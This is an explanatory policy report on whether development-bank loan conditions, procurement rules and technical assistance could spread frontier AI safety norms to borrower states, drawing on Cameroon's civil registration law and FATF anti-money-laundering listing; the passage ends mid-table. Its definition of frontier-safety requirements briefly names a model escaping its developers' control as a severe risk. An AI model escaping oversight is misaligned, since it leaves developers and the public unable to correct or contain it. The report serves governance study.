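# How lending conditions and technical assistance spread AI safety norms to states without frontier labs

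## What would be spread, to which states, and by what means?

A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Other countries buy those models, host the data centres that run them, or adapt versions that anyone can download. The European Union and three US states now have laws that require developers to check their strongest models for severe dangers and report serious accidents. Most countries have no such law and no developers it would apply to.

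Many states without frontier labs follow detailed international rules on money laundering, dams, aircraft and nuclear plants that they had little part in writing. Lenders and donors did much to spread these rules, either by making money conditional on them or by paying for experts to explain them. Whether rules for advanced AI could spread the same way depends partly on their content, since some make sense only for the company that trains the model.

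### What frontier-safety requirements are

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains models at or near the highest level of capability. A frontier-safety requirement is a rule aimed at the severe risks of such models, such as help in making biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model that escapes its developers' control. These requirements depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how it is used. People often confuse them with the "high-risk" rules of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, which apply to AI in certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring or critical infrastructure, and can cover even a weak model.

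The oldest of them is the published safety framework, in which a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will look for them, and what it will do if it finds them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) traces the form to a policy that the US lab Anthropic published in September 2023. Such frameworks are built on "if-then commitments": if a model has a given ability, a given safeguard must already be in place.

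A framework of this kind is only as good as the tests behind it. Developers put questions about dangerous knowledge to the model, set it long practical tasks, and run "uplift" studies, which measure how much further people get with the model's help than without it. OpenAI, for instance, draws one of its lines where a model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A careless tester can miss such an ability by not trying hard enough to bring it out. Of the twelve company frameworks that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares, only seven address this problem. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

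Security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, is a separate matter. A thief who copies the weights has the model without any of the controls that the developer placed around it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that as of September 2024 no company had reached level three on a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company's defences would probably stop a cybercrime syndicate.

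Incident reporting rules set deadlines for developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives a developer two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

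Governments could oversee large computing sites because training a frontier model takes a huge, power-hungry building full of scarce chips, which is hard to hide. Belfield proposes that governments start with reports on large data centres, add anonymised usage reports, and in time send inspectors, so that nobody can carry out a secret training run. When Belfield wrote, a US executive order already required some of this reporting. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and neither the EU's duties for model developers nor California's law contains a replacement, so compute oversight remains closer to a proposal than the other items.

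The last practice is the outside audit, in which a third party checks whether the developer did what it promised. Illinois has gone furthest on audits. Its law requires an annual independent audit of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*).

In 2026 these requirements have three main homes:

- In the EU, the EU AI Act's *Article 55* binds providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" (by presumption, models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations) to evaluate them and deal with the risks.
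- In California, Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, obliges large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents.
- Company frameworks contain promises about most of the same things, without a law behind them unless a statute such as California's applies.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties by demanding documents, obtaining access to a model, ordering corrective measures and fining a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to show compliance with the Act, and those that don't sign it must show compliance some other way.

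The company promises are weaker. At or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, twenty companies pledged to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues count eight that had not. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve published documents and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every best practice its peers already used would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. A lender that only required a supplier to "have a safety framework" would therefore be asking for very little.

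### States without frontier labs

Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, offer a workable test for identifying states without frontier labs. A state hosts no frontier developer if no company headquartered there has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. France and Canada were borderline cases in July 2026, because Mistral and Cohere train their own general-purpose models, though outside estimates put these below that threshold.

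Most borrower states, meaning states without a frontier lab that take loans, grants or guarantees from development lenders, are far from building frontier models. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes three steps for developing countries: adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local needs, or advance the technology by building frontier models and the infrastructure for them. It judges the last step unrealistic for most developing countries in the near future. This classification is useful, but it needs a separate category for countries that host very large data centres for foreign companies without doing any frontier research. For safety purposes, these countries are quite different from those that only buy chatbots.

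Malawi is an example of a state that mainly uses models. Farmers there can get advice from Ulangizi, a WhatsApp chatbot that the nonprofit Opportunity International built on OpenAI's technology. Malawi cannot inspect OpenAI's training runs or control how the company secures its model weights, but it could still ask for evidence of safety testing. In *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to carry out California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect many governments to want confidence that a model has passed appropriate safety tests before they allow it in, and reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

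Foreign technology companies have built a cluster of large data centres in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. A host government controls land, grid connections and physical access, so the rules on computing sites and the security of model weights matter much more in Malaysia than in Malawi.

Kenya has organisations that adapt open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Jacaranda Health, a maternal care nonprofit, trained Meta's Llama model further in Swahili. An organisation that does this becomes a small-scale developer. Further training can weaken the original company's safeguards without the company ever learning of it, so safety tests should be run on the adapted version. Kenya also buys foreign AI services. The three kinds overlap, and a single loan could involve more than one.

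Seven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped also borrow from development banks: Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. Kenya, Nigeria and Chile had bills that would make model providers assess risks, but none had passed by July 2026. Brazil's binding assessment duties applied to its courts and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, but not to model developers. South Africa had withdrawn its draft AI policy in April and had nothing else that met the study's test. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

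The analyst Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues dispute, doubts that this gap is worth filling. He thinks states without labs cannot constrain frontier developers through domestic law and would do better to govern how people deploy the models. That is a reason not to copy California's statute into Kenyan law, but it is a weaker objection to rules on lending and purchasing, because lenders mostly finance deployment.

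### Three channels and four explanations

The lenders are mainly multilateral development banks, which many governments own jointly. The World Bank is the best known. These banks and the donor governments have three ways to spread a standard to other countries.

A loan condition makes money depend on what the recipient does. A bank might withhold budget support until a government has issued a decree on AI incident reporting. Lenders call such a required first step a prior action. A procurement condition applies to whatever the loan buys. For example, a health ministry could accept bids only from suppliers that hand over their safety-test results. This changes what suppliers must do without requiring a change in the country's law. Technical assistance is expert help, training, model laws or equipment. A donor might fund a small team that learns to test adapted AI models. A government that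 ignores the advice usually loses little beyond the assistance itself.

Political scientists study the results as policy diffusion, in which one state's adoption of a rule makes others more likely to adopt it. In the standard account, *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (2006), Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett ask why so many governments opened their markets and held elections in the late twentieth century, and they distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion.

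*Coercion* is the use of power, often financial, to change what a weaker government finds worthwhile. The usual example is International Monetary Fund (IMF) loans with policy conditions. *Competition* leads a government to match its rivals' policies. Developing countries became much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once the countries they competed with for investment had signed. *Learning* means that a government changes its beliefs because it has seen how a policy turned out elsewhere. For example, more countries signed these investment treaties in years when the treaties were most strongly correlated with inflows of foreign investment. *Emulation* means that a government adopts a policy because it is seen as part of what a proper modern state does, even without evidence that the policy works. Between 1950 and 1970 all countries, rich and poor, democratic or not,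 expanded mass schooling for this reason.

Loan conditions roughly correspond to coercion and technical assistance to learning, but Simmons and colleagues warn that the distinction is not sharp. The IMF's research department spreads ideas that some governments adopt out of conviction or deference, without any loan condition. They also cite work by James Vreeland, who found that governments often accept IMF loans because they *want* someone outside to impose the conditions. A finance minister who already favours a reform can use the lender's conditions to justify it to opponents at home.

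To show that coercion explains a policy, a researcher has to identify a powerful actor, show that it favoured the policy, and show how it applied pressure. For frontier safety, the actor's support for the policy can't be assumed. The World Bank's report advises governments to start from voluntary industry standards, to use existing laws where markets fail to protect people, and to avoid regulations that create unnecessary barriers. Given that advice, the Bank may not be eager to demand new statutes.

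Two governments can also write similar rules because they face similar problems, without any norm having spread between them. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) makes this point about the public lists in which governments disclose their AI systems. The lists may look alike because one copied another, or because there are only so many ways to describe an AI system.

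The US state laws are a clearer case of copying. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that Illinois modelled its law on those of California and New York. The governor signed it in July 2026, when California's law had been in force for about six months and New York's had not yet taken effect. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged it too early to assess in detail how such laws affect risk, so Illinois can hardly have learned from their results. Emulation is a better explanation, along with the political aim Dougherty describes of building a national framework from state laws while Congress did nothing. A borrower state that adopted the same rules now would also have little evidence of how well they work.

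### Norms, laws and practices

"Spread" can mean three things. A norm has spread when governments or companies accept that a responsible actor should do something, such as testing a model before release. A law has spread when a legislature or regulator makes that action binding. A practice has spread when people run the tests and file the reports.

A norm can spread without the policies or money needed to carry it out. Simmons and colleagues cite Strang and Chang's study of International Labour Organization treaties on welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The poorer signatories lacked the money to follow through. Simmons and colleagues think a new norm can be strong enough to win signatures from states that have no means of acting on it, so they do not attribute the poorer states' failure to bad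 faith.

AI rules already show part of this pattern. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions studied by Schwab and colleagues have provisions in at least three of the four areas the study covers (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22 percent of all the provisions are in binding law. The researchers coded only what the texts require, so the study does not show whether anyone reports incidents or whether authorities act on the reports.

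Company practice can also come before law. Anthropic and others were writing safety frameworks before any statute required one, and legislators in the EU, California and New York then drew on those frameworks. A borrower state might even get some of the safety practices without passing its own law, since a lab that tests a model to satisfy the EU will often sell the same model in Kenya.

Schwab and colleagues set out two opposing views of how far that goes. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much and the code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. Christoph replies, in effect, that a developer can still vary the paperwork cheaply, giving European customers full risk documentation and customers elsewhere the bare minimum. On that view, a ministry in Malawi may well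 get the same model as one in France, but it will see the test results only if it, or whoever is paying, makes them a condition of the purchase.

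## How does a loan turn a foreign standard into domestic law?

A development bank cannot pass laws in a borrower state, but it can study the existing law and recommend changes, offer money once the government has made them, write duties into a loan contract, pay for results, or pay people to help draft a bill. Lenders often combine these methods. Cameroon's 2024 law on registering births, marriages and deaths resulted from one such combination, and enough of the documents are public to trace it from the early drafts to the loan.

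### Diagnosis and policy advice

Many reforms start with a study in which bank staff or consultants compare a country's laws and offices with a UN guideline, a treaty or what they regard as good practice, and list the gaps. Whoever wrote that benchmark has in effect set the standard for the reform. No loan money depends on the study yet, and the government has not promised to follow it.

The study still has consequences, because staff later choose loan conditions based on the problems it identified. The World Bank described the ten conditions it intended for a second budget-support loan to Cameroon as grounded in "in-depth analyses" (*Cameroon Second Fiscal Sustainability, Inclusive and Sustainable Growth Development Policy Financing*, 2023). A government that dislikes a recommendation would do well to contest it at this stage, before it becomes a loan condition.

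### Prior actions in budget support

Budget support goes into a government's general budget rather than to a particular road or clinic. The government can spend it on almost anything outside a list of excluded items, so the lender obtains policy changes by requiring them as "prior actions" before it approves the loan.

Prior actions can be very specific. The World Bank's *First Fiscal Sustainability, Inclusive, and Sustainable Growth Development Policy Financing* (2022), for a $100 million loan to Cameroon, lists nine of them and cites the decree, law or letter that proves the government acted for nearly all of them. One required schools to let pregnant girls attend, overriding a 1980 circular, and the proof was two circulars issued in April 2022. Another was a law on managing the road network, which parliament had already passed. Bank staff and the government negotiate the list, but the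 government's ministries write the decrees.

Much of the proof was produced about two weeks before the Bank's loan document, which is dated 17 November 2022. Ministers signed orders on decentralisation and teacher recruitment on 2 November, and a letter confirming the new water policy has the same date. The loan timetable probably affected when officials signed, whether or not it affected the content.

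The Bank released the money in a single payment after approval, provided it was satisfied with the reform programme and with Cameroon's economic policy. That left it little to withhold if the government later lost interest. Cameroon had to refund any money it spent on excluded items, but the refund clause did not apply if a later minister repealed or ignored a decree. In the same document, Bank staff warned that Cameroonian cabinet decisions and ministerial announcements are often "dropped or reversed" for lack of follow-up or resources. Their remedy was to involve the presidency and the prime minister's office from the start.

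Withholding the next loan is the stronger sanction. The Bank planned three consecutive loans to Cameroon, and the 2022 document lists "triggers", the steps the Bank expected Cameroon to take before the second and third. A trigger is an expected prior action for a later loan, and the Bank and the government can still change it.

### Covenants in a project loan

A project loan pays for a specific project, and the lender releases the money over several years as the work goes on. The contract contains covenants, which are promises about how the borrower will run the project. For example, *Harmonizing and Improving Statistics in West and Central Africa*, a commitment plan from Cameroon's statistics office (INS Cameroun), forms part of the financing agreement. It lists measures that the borrower "shall carry out or cause to be carried out", with timetables, staffing, training, reporting and a way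 to handle complaints. The lender had already set the general standard in its safeguard policies, and the borrower negotiates how to meet it in this project.

Because much of the loan has yet to be paid out, the lender can respond to a breach by suspending payments or cancelling the remainder. In serious cases, it can also demand early repayment. It will usually try a corrective plan first, since it also wants the project finished.

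A covenant binds the borrower for only one project, and most of its duties end when the project does. If a loan for a tax office required safety tests on the office's AI system, a private hospital could still buy the same model without any tests. Prior actions can change the law for everyone, although the lender has less influence over what happens afterward.

### Payment for verified results

Under results-based lending, which the World Bank calls Program-for-Results, the lender and the government agree on a set of results and a price for each. The lender pays for a result after someone verifies that the government has achieved it. A hypothetical contract might offer $2 million for every 100,000 births that clerks record in a new digital register. A government that misses the target does not breach the contract, but it doesn't get the money.

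Budget support also has targets, but payment does not depend on meeting them. Cameroon's 2022 loan had a target of adding 250,000 vulnerable households to a social registry by 2024, starting from zero. The prior action was only the prime minister's order setting the registry's rules.

In March 2025 the Bank approved one loan of each kind for Cameroon on the same day. The results-based loan, IMPACT, was meant to help carry out several policies that the budget-support loan had encouraged, including changes to tax policy, treasury management and the oversight of state companies (World Bank, 2025). The pairing is sensible because one loan rewards the government for adopting a policy and the other for making it work. But its value depends on which results are chosen, and officials can learn to produce whatever the verifier counts.

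### Drafting the law itself

A donor can also pay for experts who help write a bill. The foreign standard then enters domestic law as part of the text. The donor spends its money before any law exists, mostly on experts and meetings.

Drafting help can shape a law's content because a loan condition may require little more than that a government "enact a civil registration law". Cameroon's law has 130 sections. Somebody has to decide what goes into them, and a ministry with few specialist lawyers may welcome a finished draft. Drafting help still looks like the weakest of the instruments, since a government whose parliament rejects the bill normally owes nothing.

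### Cameroon's civil registration law

*ID4D: Diagnostic of ID Systems in Cameroon*, a World Bank study by Ntonifor Epse Mengot, Eichholtzer and colleagues, reports that about 7.5 million Cameroonians, roughly one in three, had no official proof of identity. *A story of inequality*, a 2024 World Bank blog post by three Bank employees, reports that about 1.67 million pupils had no birth certificate, which children needed to sit the exam at the end of primary school. A certificate cost 32,700 CFA francs on average, when the minimum wage was 41,875.

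Work on a new law began before the Bank made it a condition of any loan. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator, an American advocacy group, started helping with the bill in 2020. *Cameroon's New Civil Registration Law* (2025), the group's own account, says that its 2021 recommendations went into later drafts and strengthened the provisions on registration, vital statistics and data protection. In November 2021 the group ran a three-day workshop for the civil registration office, the health ministry and the statistics institute, which the German development agency GIZ and UNICEF also attended. The group credits this process with bringing the law into line with international standards. It has an interest in crediting its own work, but the dates place the drafting before the loans.

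When the Bank approved its first budget-support loan a year later, its triggers for the second did not include a new civil registration law. The closest was a demand to remove the limits that two articles of a 1981 ordinance placed on married women's work and bank accounts. The new law apparently later replaced that ordinance. By April 2023, the Bank's concept note for the second loan included modernising civil registration and identification. It listed November 2023 as the likely approval date and $100 million as the amount.

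A small group of colleagues handled the diagnosis, the advice and the loan conditions, which look like separate instruments on paper. Amina Coulibaly, an economist who jointly led the first loan and was a contact for the second, wrote the 2024 blog post with a colleague and Reina Ntonifor Epse Mengot, the lead author of the identity study. They reported two years of "strong policy dialogue" with the government, alongside UNICEF, and Bank support for updating the registration law.

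President Paul Biya enacted the law on 23 December 2024, according to Biometric Update's *New civil registration law refocuses Cameroon's push for SDG 16.9 legal ID*. The Bank's board approved the second loan on 14 March 2025, more than fifteen months later than planned. The amount had doubled to $200 million. In *Budget support* (2025), Cameroon's economy ministry, MINEPAT, attributed the money to reforms the government had already carried out.

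The World Bank later called the law "a critical prior action" in a 2026 statement on digital trust. The statement does not name the loan, but it appears to be the second one. That loan's concept note included the reform, the law came less than three months before the loan's approval, and the Bank's announcement of the loan mentioned better access to identity documents.

The loan's effect is harder to judge. The government had been working on the bill for years and may well have wanted it. The loan also depended on a whole package of reforms, so nobody can tell how much of the money depended on this bill or attribute the delay to it. Most plausibly, donor-funded advisers supplied part of the text and the loan gave ministers a reason to finish. Researchers need the drafting history to avoid overstating the Bank's role, and the loan documents to see the deadline.

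The law makes timely registration and first certificates free, gives parents 90 days to register a birth, and provides for digital certificates and a personal identification number. Practice has changed more slowly than the law. In March 2026 the Norwegian Refugee Council, which helps displaced people obtain documents, still found the system "largely manual and paper-based" (*Securing every child's identity*). Parents who missed the deadline still had to go to court and pay fees. In October 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Cameroon partners with Liber Technologies to pursue CRVS reforms*, the registration office and a Luxembourg-based company were still discussing how to finance and run the digital system.

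This isn't yet proof of paper compliance, because fifteen months is a short time to rebuild a national registry and the government's own plan runs to 2029. But the Bank cites Cameroon to support its view that tying reforms to budget support drives "durable legal and institutional change", and so far the case is good evidence only for the legal part. If the second loan paid out all at once, as the first did, the Bank's remaining financial leverage lies mostly in future lending. The Early Warning System's *Cameroon Third Fiscal Sustainability, Inclusive and Sustainable Growth Development Policy Financing* (2023), an entry in a database of development projects, lists a proposed third loan of $100 million.

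Some children got certificates without waiting for the law. In April 2024 the Bank and the justice and education ministries ran a month-long drive for pupils who would otherwise have missed their exams. The Norwegian Refugee Council pays for mobile court sessions where 500 to 1,000 children typically get certificates. These efforts depended more on clerks, judges and travel money than on a new statute.

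### The "legal fabric" around AI

A lender can influence AI rules without asking for an AI law. Ng (2025), in *Multilateral Development Banks and the Legal Fabric of Global Data and AI Governance*, argues that development banks build a "legal fabric" out of binding and nonbinding documents. Besides the familiar funding, technical assistance and advice on drafting national laws, this fabric includes loan agreements, project appraisals, operational manuals, risk assessment frameworks, design principles, playbooks for policymakers and terms of reference, which tell a consultant what to deliver. Together they shape and stabilise norms that affect AI systems, often through data protection and cybercrime law.

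A foreign standard could enter a country quietly through a consultant's terms of reference. Suppose a bank hires a consultant to write a country's AI strategy and asks for a list of high-risk uses modelled on the EU's. The ministry adopts the strategy, a procurement office copies the list into its tender forms, and suppliers start to follow it. Parliament has not voted on any of this, so someone who counted only AI statutes would record no influence.

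According to the World Bank's profile, Jeremy Ng is a lawyer in its legal department who advises on AI and the digital economy in more than 20 countries, and a co-author of the *World Development Report 2026*. This background makes Ng's description of how these documents work more credible. Ng also warns against rules driven from the top down by the global North and wants people affected by AI systems to help write them, which is notable coming from a Bank lawyer.

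The argument is so broad that, if every manual and playbook belongs to the fabric, it is hard to find a case that would count against it. In Cameroon, the dates at least help separate the advisers' work from the loan condition. For an AI rule, a researcher would need similar evidence of which document first contained the rule, who pressed for it, and whether officials still followed it after the project closed.

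It can also be hard to hold a development bank accountable for a bad rule. *Digitalization, development banks and deficiencies*, a 2026 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, argues that the banks' complaint procedures suit digital projects poorly because they were developed in response to harm from physical infrastructure. The banks also have broad legal immunities, so people can rarely sue them instead. Unlike a family displaced by a dam, someone whom an algorithm drops from a list of benefit recipients may never find out what happened.

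The World Bank now intends to use the stronger instruments as well. In its 2026 statement, the Bank describes legal groundwork for data protection, cybersecurity and AI governance as tied directly to budget-support agreements. Its promise for the contracts that countries sign for digital financing covers only cybersecurity and data protection.

### When a borrower accepts, and when it enforces

A simple model helps explain why a government might take a loan, pass the law and then do little to enforce it. The government accepts the loan if the loan's value, less the cost of the condition, exceeds its outside option, the best deal it can get elsewhere. It enforces the new law if the penalty it expects for not enforcing it exceeds the money it would save.

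A loan's value to the borrower is its advantage over borrowing on the market, since the loan itself has to be repaid. Cameroon's 2022 loan, for instance, ran for twelve years on concessional terms, including a six-year grace period.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose the loan is worth $60 million more to the government than market finance. Passing the law without enforcing it costs $1 million, and passing and enforcing it costs $20 million. If the lender catches the government not enforcing the law, the government loses $50 million, perhaps because it doesn't get the next loan.

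| Situation | Comply on paper | Enforce | Refuse the loan | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of detection | 60 − 1 − 10 = 49 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 0 | Comply on paper |
| 40% chance of detection | 60 − 1 − 20 = 39 | 60 − 20 = 40 | 0 | Enforce |
| 20% chance of detection, rival offer worth $55m | 49 | 40 | 55 | Leave |

*Net gain to the government compared with market finance, in millions of dollars.*

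Enforcing the law would cost the government $19 million more than passing it only on paper. With a 20 percent chance of detection, the expected penalty for not enforcing is $10 million (20 percent of $50 million), so the government does not enforce. At 40 percent, the expected penalty is $20 million, and enforcing becomes slightly cheaper. The two costs are equal at 38 percent. A rival offer worth $55 million is worth more to the government than the loan, with or without enforcement, so the government turns down the loan.

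Detection deters a government only if the lender then imposes the penalty. If the lender punishes only half of the failures it finds, a 40 percent chance of detection produces an expected penalty of just $10 million, and the government goes back to complying on paper. Lenders sometimes pay even when reforms are late. In July 2022 the IMF released about $73 million to Cameroon while describing the country's performance as "mixed", with structural reforms delayed in some key areas. Such leniency can be justified, especially during an economic shock, but borrowers will notice it.

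Stricter monitoring also makes the loan less attractive. In the example, raising detection from 20 to 40 percent cuts the government's best result from $49 million to $40 million, so a rival offer worth $45 million would now be the better choice. A bank that tightens its checks may therefore get better enforcement from the borrowers it keeps but lose some borrowers to rivals.

A donor can avoid this problem by paying part of the cost of enforcement. Suppose it covers $12 million of the $20 million. Enforcing then leaves the government with $52 million, compared with $49 million for paper compliance, so it enforces even at 20 percent detection. The government would still do better with the rival's $55 million, so the donor would have to cover more than $15 million to keep the borrower. This kind of help may do more than a threat would in Cameroon, where the registration office was still looking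 for ways to pay for its digital system almost a year after the law passed.

The model treats the government as a single actor with a single budget, and it leaves out any benefit the country gets from the law. A government that expects to gain from accurate birth records may enforce the law even without a penalty. The ministry that receives the money also doesn't always pay for carrying out the law. Cameroon's finance ministry was the implementing agency for the 2022 loan, while the civil registration office has to train the clerks and digitise the registers. Even if the finance minister is very worried about losing the next loan, that office may still lack the money to enforce the law.

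## How did anti-money-laundering and banking rules reach states that did not write them?

Cameroon passed its civil registration law in anticipation of a World Bank loan, but laws against money laundering spread to nearly every country mostly through a small group of governments that lends no money and cannot make binding rules. A committee of bank supervisors wrote the rules on how much capital banks must hold, and many regulators with no seat on the committee adopted them. In both cases, countries seem to have acted more to keep foreign banks and investors than to meet loan conditions, although the IMF and the World Bank helped spread the rules.

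### The Financial Action Task Force

Money laundering means hiding where criminal money came from so that its owners can spend it openly. The United States made laundering a crime in the 1980s, during its war on drugs. According to the political scientist Julia Morse, US officials soon realised that acting alone would put US banks at a disadvantage without solving the problem. In 1989 the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which now has about 40 members.

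Under FATF's 40 Recommendations, governments should make money laundering and terrorist financing crimes and set up an office to receive banks' reports of suspicious payments. Banks must also identify their customers and check the risky ones more closely, a duty called "know your customer". Most countries outside FATF belong to regional bodies that have promised to follow the same standards. Morse describes this as "a very unequal system", because FATF's members write rules that everyone else has to meet.

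FATF or a regional body checks a country's compliance through a mutual evaluation. Assessors from other member states spend about a year on it, including a visit to the country, according to *The Financial Action Task Force* (2015), a guide from the anti-corruption research centre U4. They grade the country's laws and now also how well those laws work. The newest round of evaluations began in late 2025 and puts more weight on effectiveness, according to Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026).

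A country with too many failing grades gets time to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF can put it on one of two public lists. The "grey list" is for countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by set dates, and FATF doesn't tell anyone to stop dealing with them. The "black list" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against the first two and to apply extra checks to Myanmar.

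Rich countries can end up on the grey list too. On 30 October 2026, FATF removed Monaco and Bulgaria from it, along with Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026). It also expressed concern about Vietnam's slow progress and said it would consider further steps if Vietnam had not improved by the next meeting (FIN-FSA, Finland's financial supervisor, *International cooperation*).

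### Why poor states adopted costly rules

The political scientist J. C. Sharman asked why countries with few banks and little money laundering adopted the full set of anti-money-laundering rules. In *The Money Laundry* (2011), Sharman argues that the rules brought few benefits anywhere and that their costs fell most heavily on poor countries. A small island state that sets up a financial intelligence office has to staff it with lawyers and accountants it badly needs elsewhere. If governments had been learning from other countries' results, they would have had little reason to adopt the rules.

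Sharman finds three other explanations, which correspond to what this report earlier called coercion, emulation and competition. The most visible was blacklisting. FATF placed 23 jurisdictions on an earlier blacklist in 2000 and 2001, and one official told Sharman that the threat of listing worked on policymakers "like a gun to the head". The second was socialisation. Officials from small states went to the meetings and training courses, and came to see these laws as something every respectable state has. The third was competition, since a government that wanted foreign banks and investors had to avoid looking riskier than its neighbours.

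The explanations are hard to tell apart. An official who has attended a week's training on the Recommendations may sincerely believe in them and also fear that the country will be put on the list. Sharman relies largely on interviews and on cases such as Vanuatu, Mauritius and Barbados. These are good evidence that all three pressures existed, but they cannot show how much each contributed.

The IMF and the World Bank did much of the training, and helped governments draft laws and set up the new offices. After the attacks of September 2001, they accepted FATF's Recommendations as the international standard. They began assessing countries against the Recommendations in a pilot programme in 2002, and made the assessments permanent in 2004. The IMF's board wanted assessments to be voluntary and cooperative, so FATF agreed not to start another round of blacklisting during the pilot.

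The development agencies justified this work by saying that laundering harms poor economies, but Williams (2008) found very little evidence of this. Williams attributes the agencies' interest to western governments, which were using them to bring developing countries into line with western concerns. The timing makes this plausible, although laundering may still do harm even if there is little evidence that it slows growth.

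### Listing and the speed of adoption

FATF started its present system of lists in February 2010. In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Morse uses laws against terrorist financing to measure the system's effect. Fewer than ten countries had such a law in 2001. Many passed one after the September 11 attacks, but these laws had large gaps. Only about 20 countries had a strong law by 2009, and more than 100 did by 2015.

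Countries on the FATF list moved much faster than the others. Five years after listing, nearly all of them had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted countries over the same period. Morse estimates that listing made adoption about eight times more likely. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, while about a fifth of the countries that FATF never listed did. Germany and Brazil, which FATF did not list, took longer to pass comprehensive laws than some listed countries.

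Morse attributes this to "unofficial market enforcement". A bank in New York has to decide which foreign customers need extra checks, and its regulator may fine it heavily if it gets this wrong. In 2021 banks paid close to $2 billion in fines for such failures. The list gives the bank a simple and defensible measure of risk, so it delays payments from a listed country, charges more for them or stops handling them. Banks in the listed country lose business and ask their government to pass the laws. In the Philippines, the companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad became important advocates of reform.

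Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) argues that blacklisting should work only if the publisher of the list is a credible judge and the listed countries are competing for foreign money. Consistent with this, the countries that complied fastest were those for which cross-border banking mattered most.

The comparison between listed and unlisted countries still does not isolate the effect of market pressure. When FATF lists a country, it also tells the government which laws to change and by when, and it keeps checking. Other governments and donors start paying attention too. Turkey, a FATF member, changed its law after FATF threatened to suspend its membership, a penalty that no unlisted non-member could face. Any of these pressures could speed up a law even if foreign banks ignored the list.

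### Did listing cost countries money?

Researchers disagree about how much foreign banks reacted to the listings. Morse's 2019 analysis found that lending from foreign banks to banks in listed countries fell by about 14 percent. But that estimate uses only ten countries, because the others lacked data on inflation, debt or other factors the analysis controlled for. When the sample includes all 47 countries that FATF listed in the period and 88 that it did not, the estimated fall is under 3 percent and could easily be due to chance.

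The newest evidence suggests that being listed by FATF reduces the money flowing into a country. Lagarda and Verastegui, two researchers at the Inter-American Development Bank, used quarterly and more frequent data to measure the effect in two ways. They estimated how much money would have flowed into each country without the listing, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $130 million to $260 million for a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion. They also looked for a sudden break on the day FATF published its decision, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

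Most of the fall was in emerging and developing economies, especially those open to trade and foreign capital. Money leaving the country changed less. Lagarda and Verastegui also cite an analysis of SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. It found that grey-listed countries received 7 to 10 percent fewer payments, with no consistent change in payments sent. This makes sense if foreign banks are turning away new business, because a bank can refuse an incoming transfer more easily than it can unwind an old investment.

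The cost is therefore probably real but uneven, and smaller for many countries than their officials feared. Governments had to decide whether to adopt the rules before anyone had good estimates. A finance minister who believed that foreign banks would leave had reason to pass the law, even if that belief was wrong. Fear of losses may have done more to spread the rules than the losses themselves.

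### Thousands of emails asking for an untraceable company

Companies do not always obey the laws that states pass. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman tested compliance with one FATF rule. Criminals often hide money behind a shell company, which does no real business but can own property and hold a bank account. FATF says that the authorities must be able to find the person who really owns it. In practice this depends on the firms that set up companies for a fee, which should ask each customer for proof of identity.

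In the first experiment, around 2010 and 2011, the researchers posed as 21 invented consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,770 of these firms in some 180 countries. Each consultant wanted to set up a company, mentioned tax, legal liability and confidentiality, and asked what documents the firm would need. The researchers randomly varied the customer's nationality and other details. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it demanded certified photo identification.

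Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, reports that 48 percent of all replies failed to ask for proper identification, and that 22 percent asked for no identification at all. The results for firms outside the United States show how little the customer's apparent risk mattered:

| What the email contained | Offered a company without proper identification | Offered one with full identification | Did not reply |
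|---|---|---|---|
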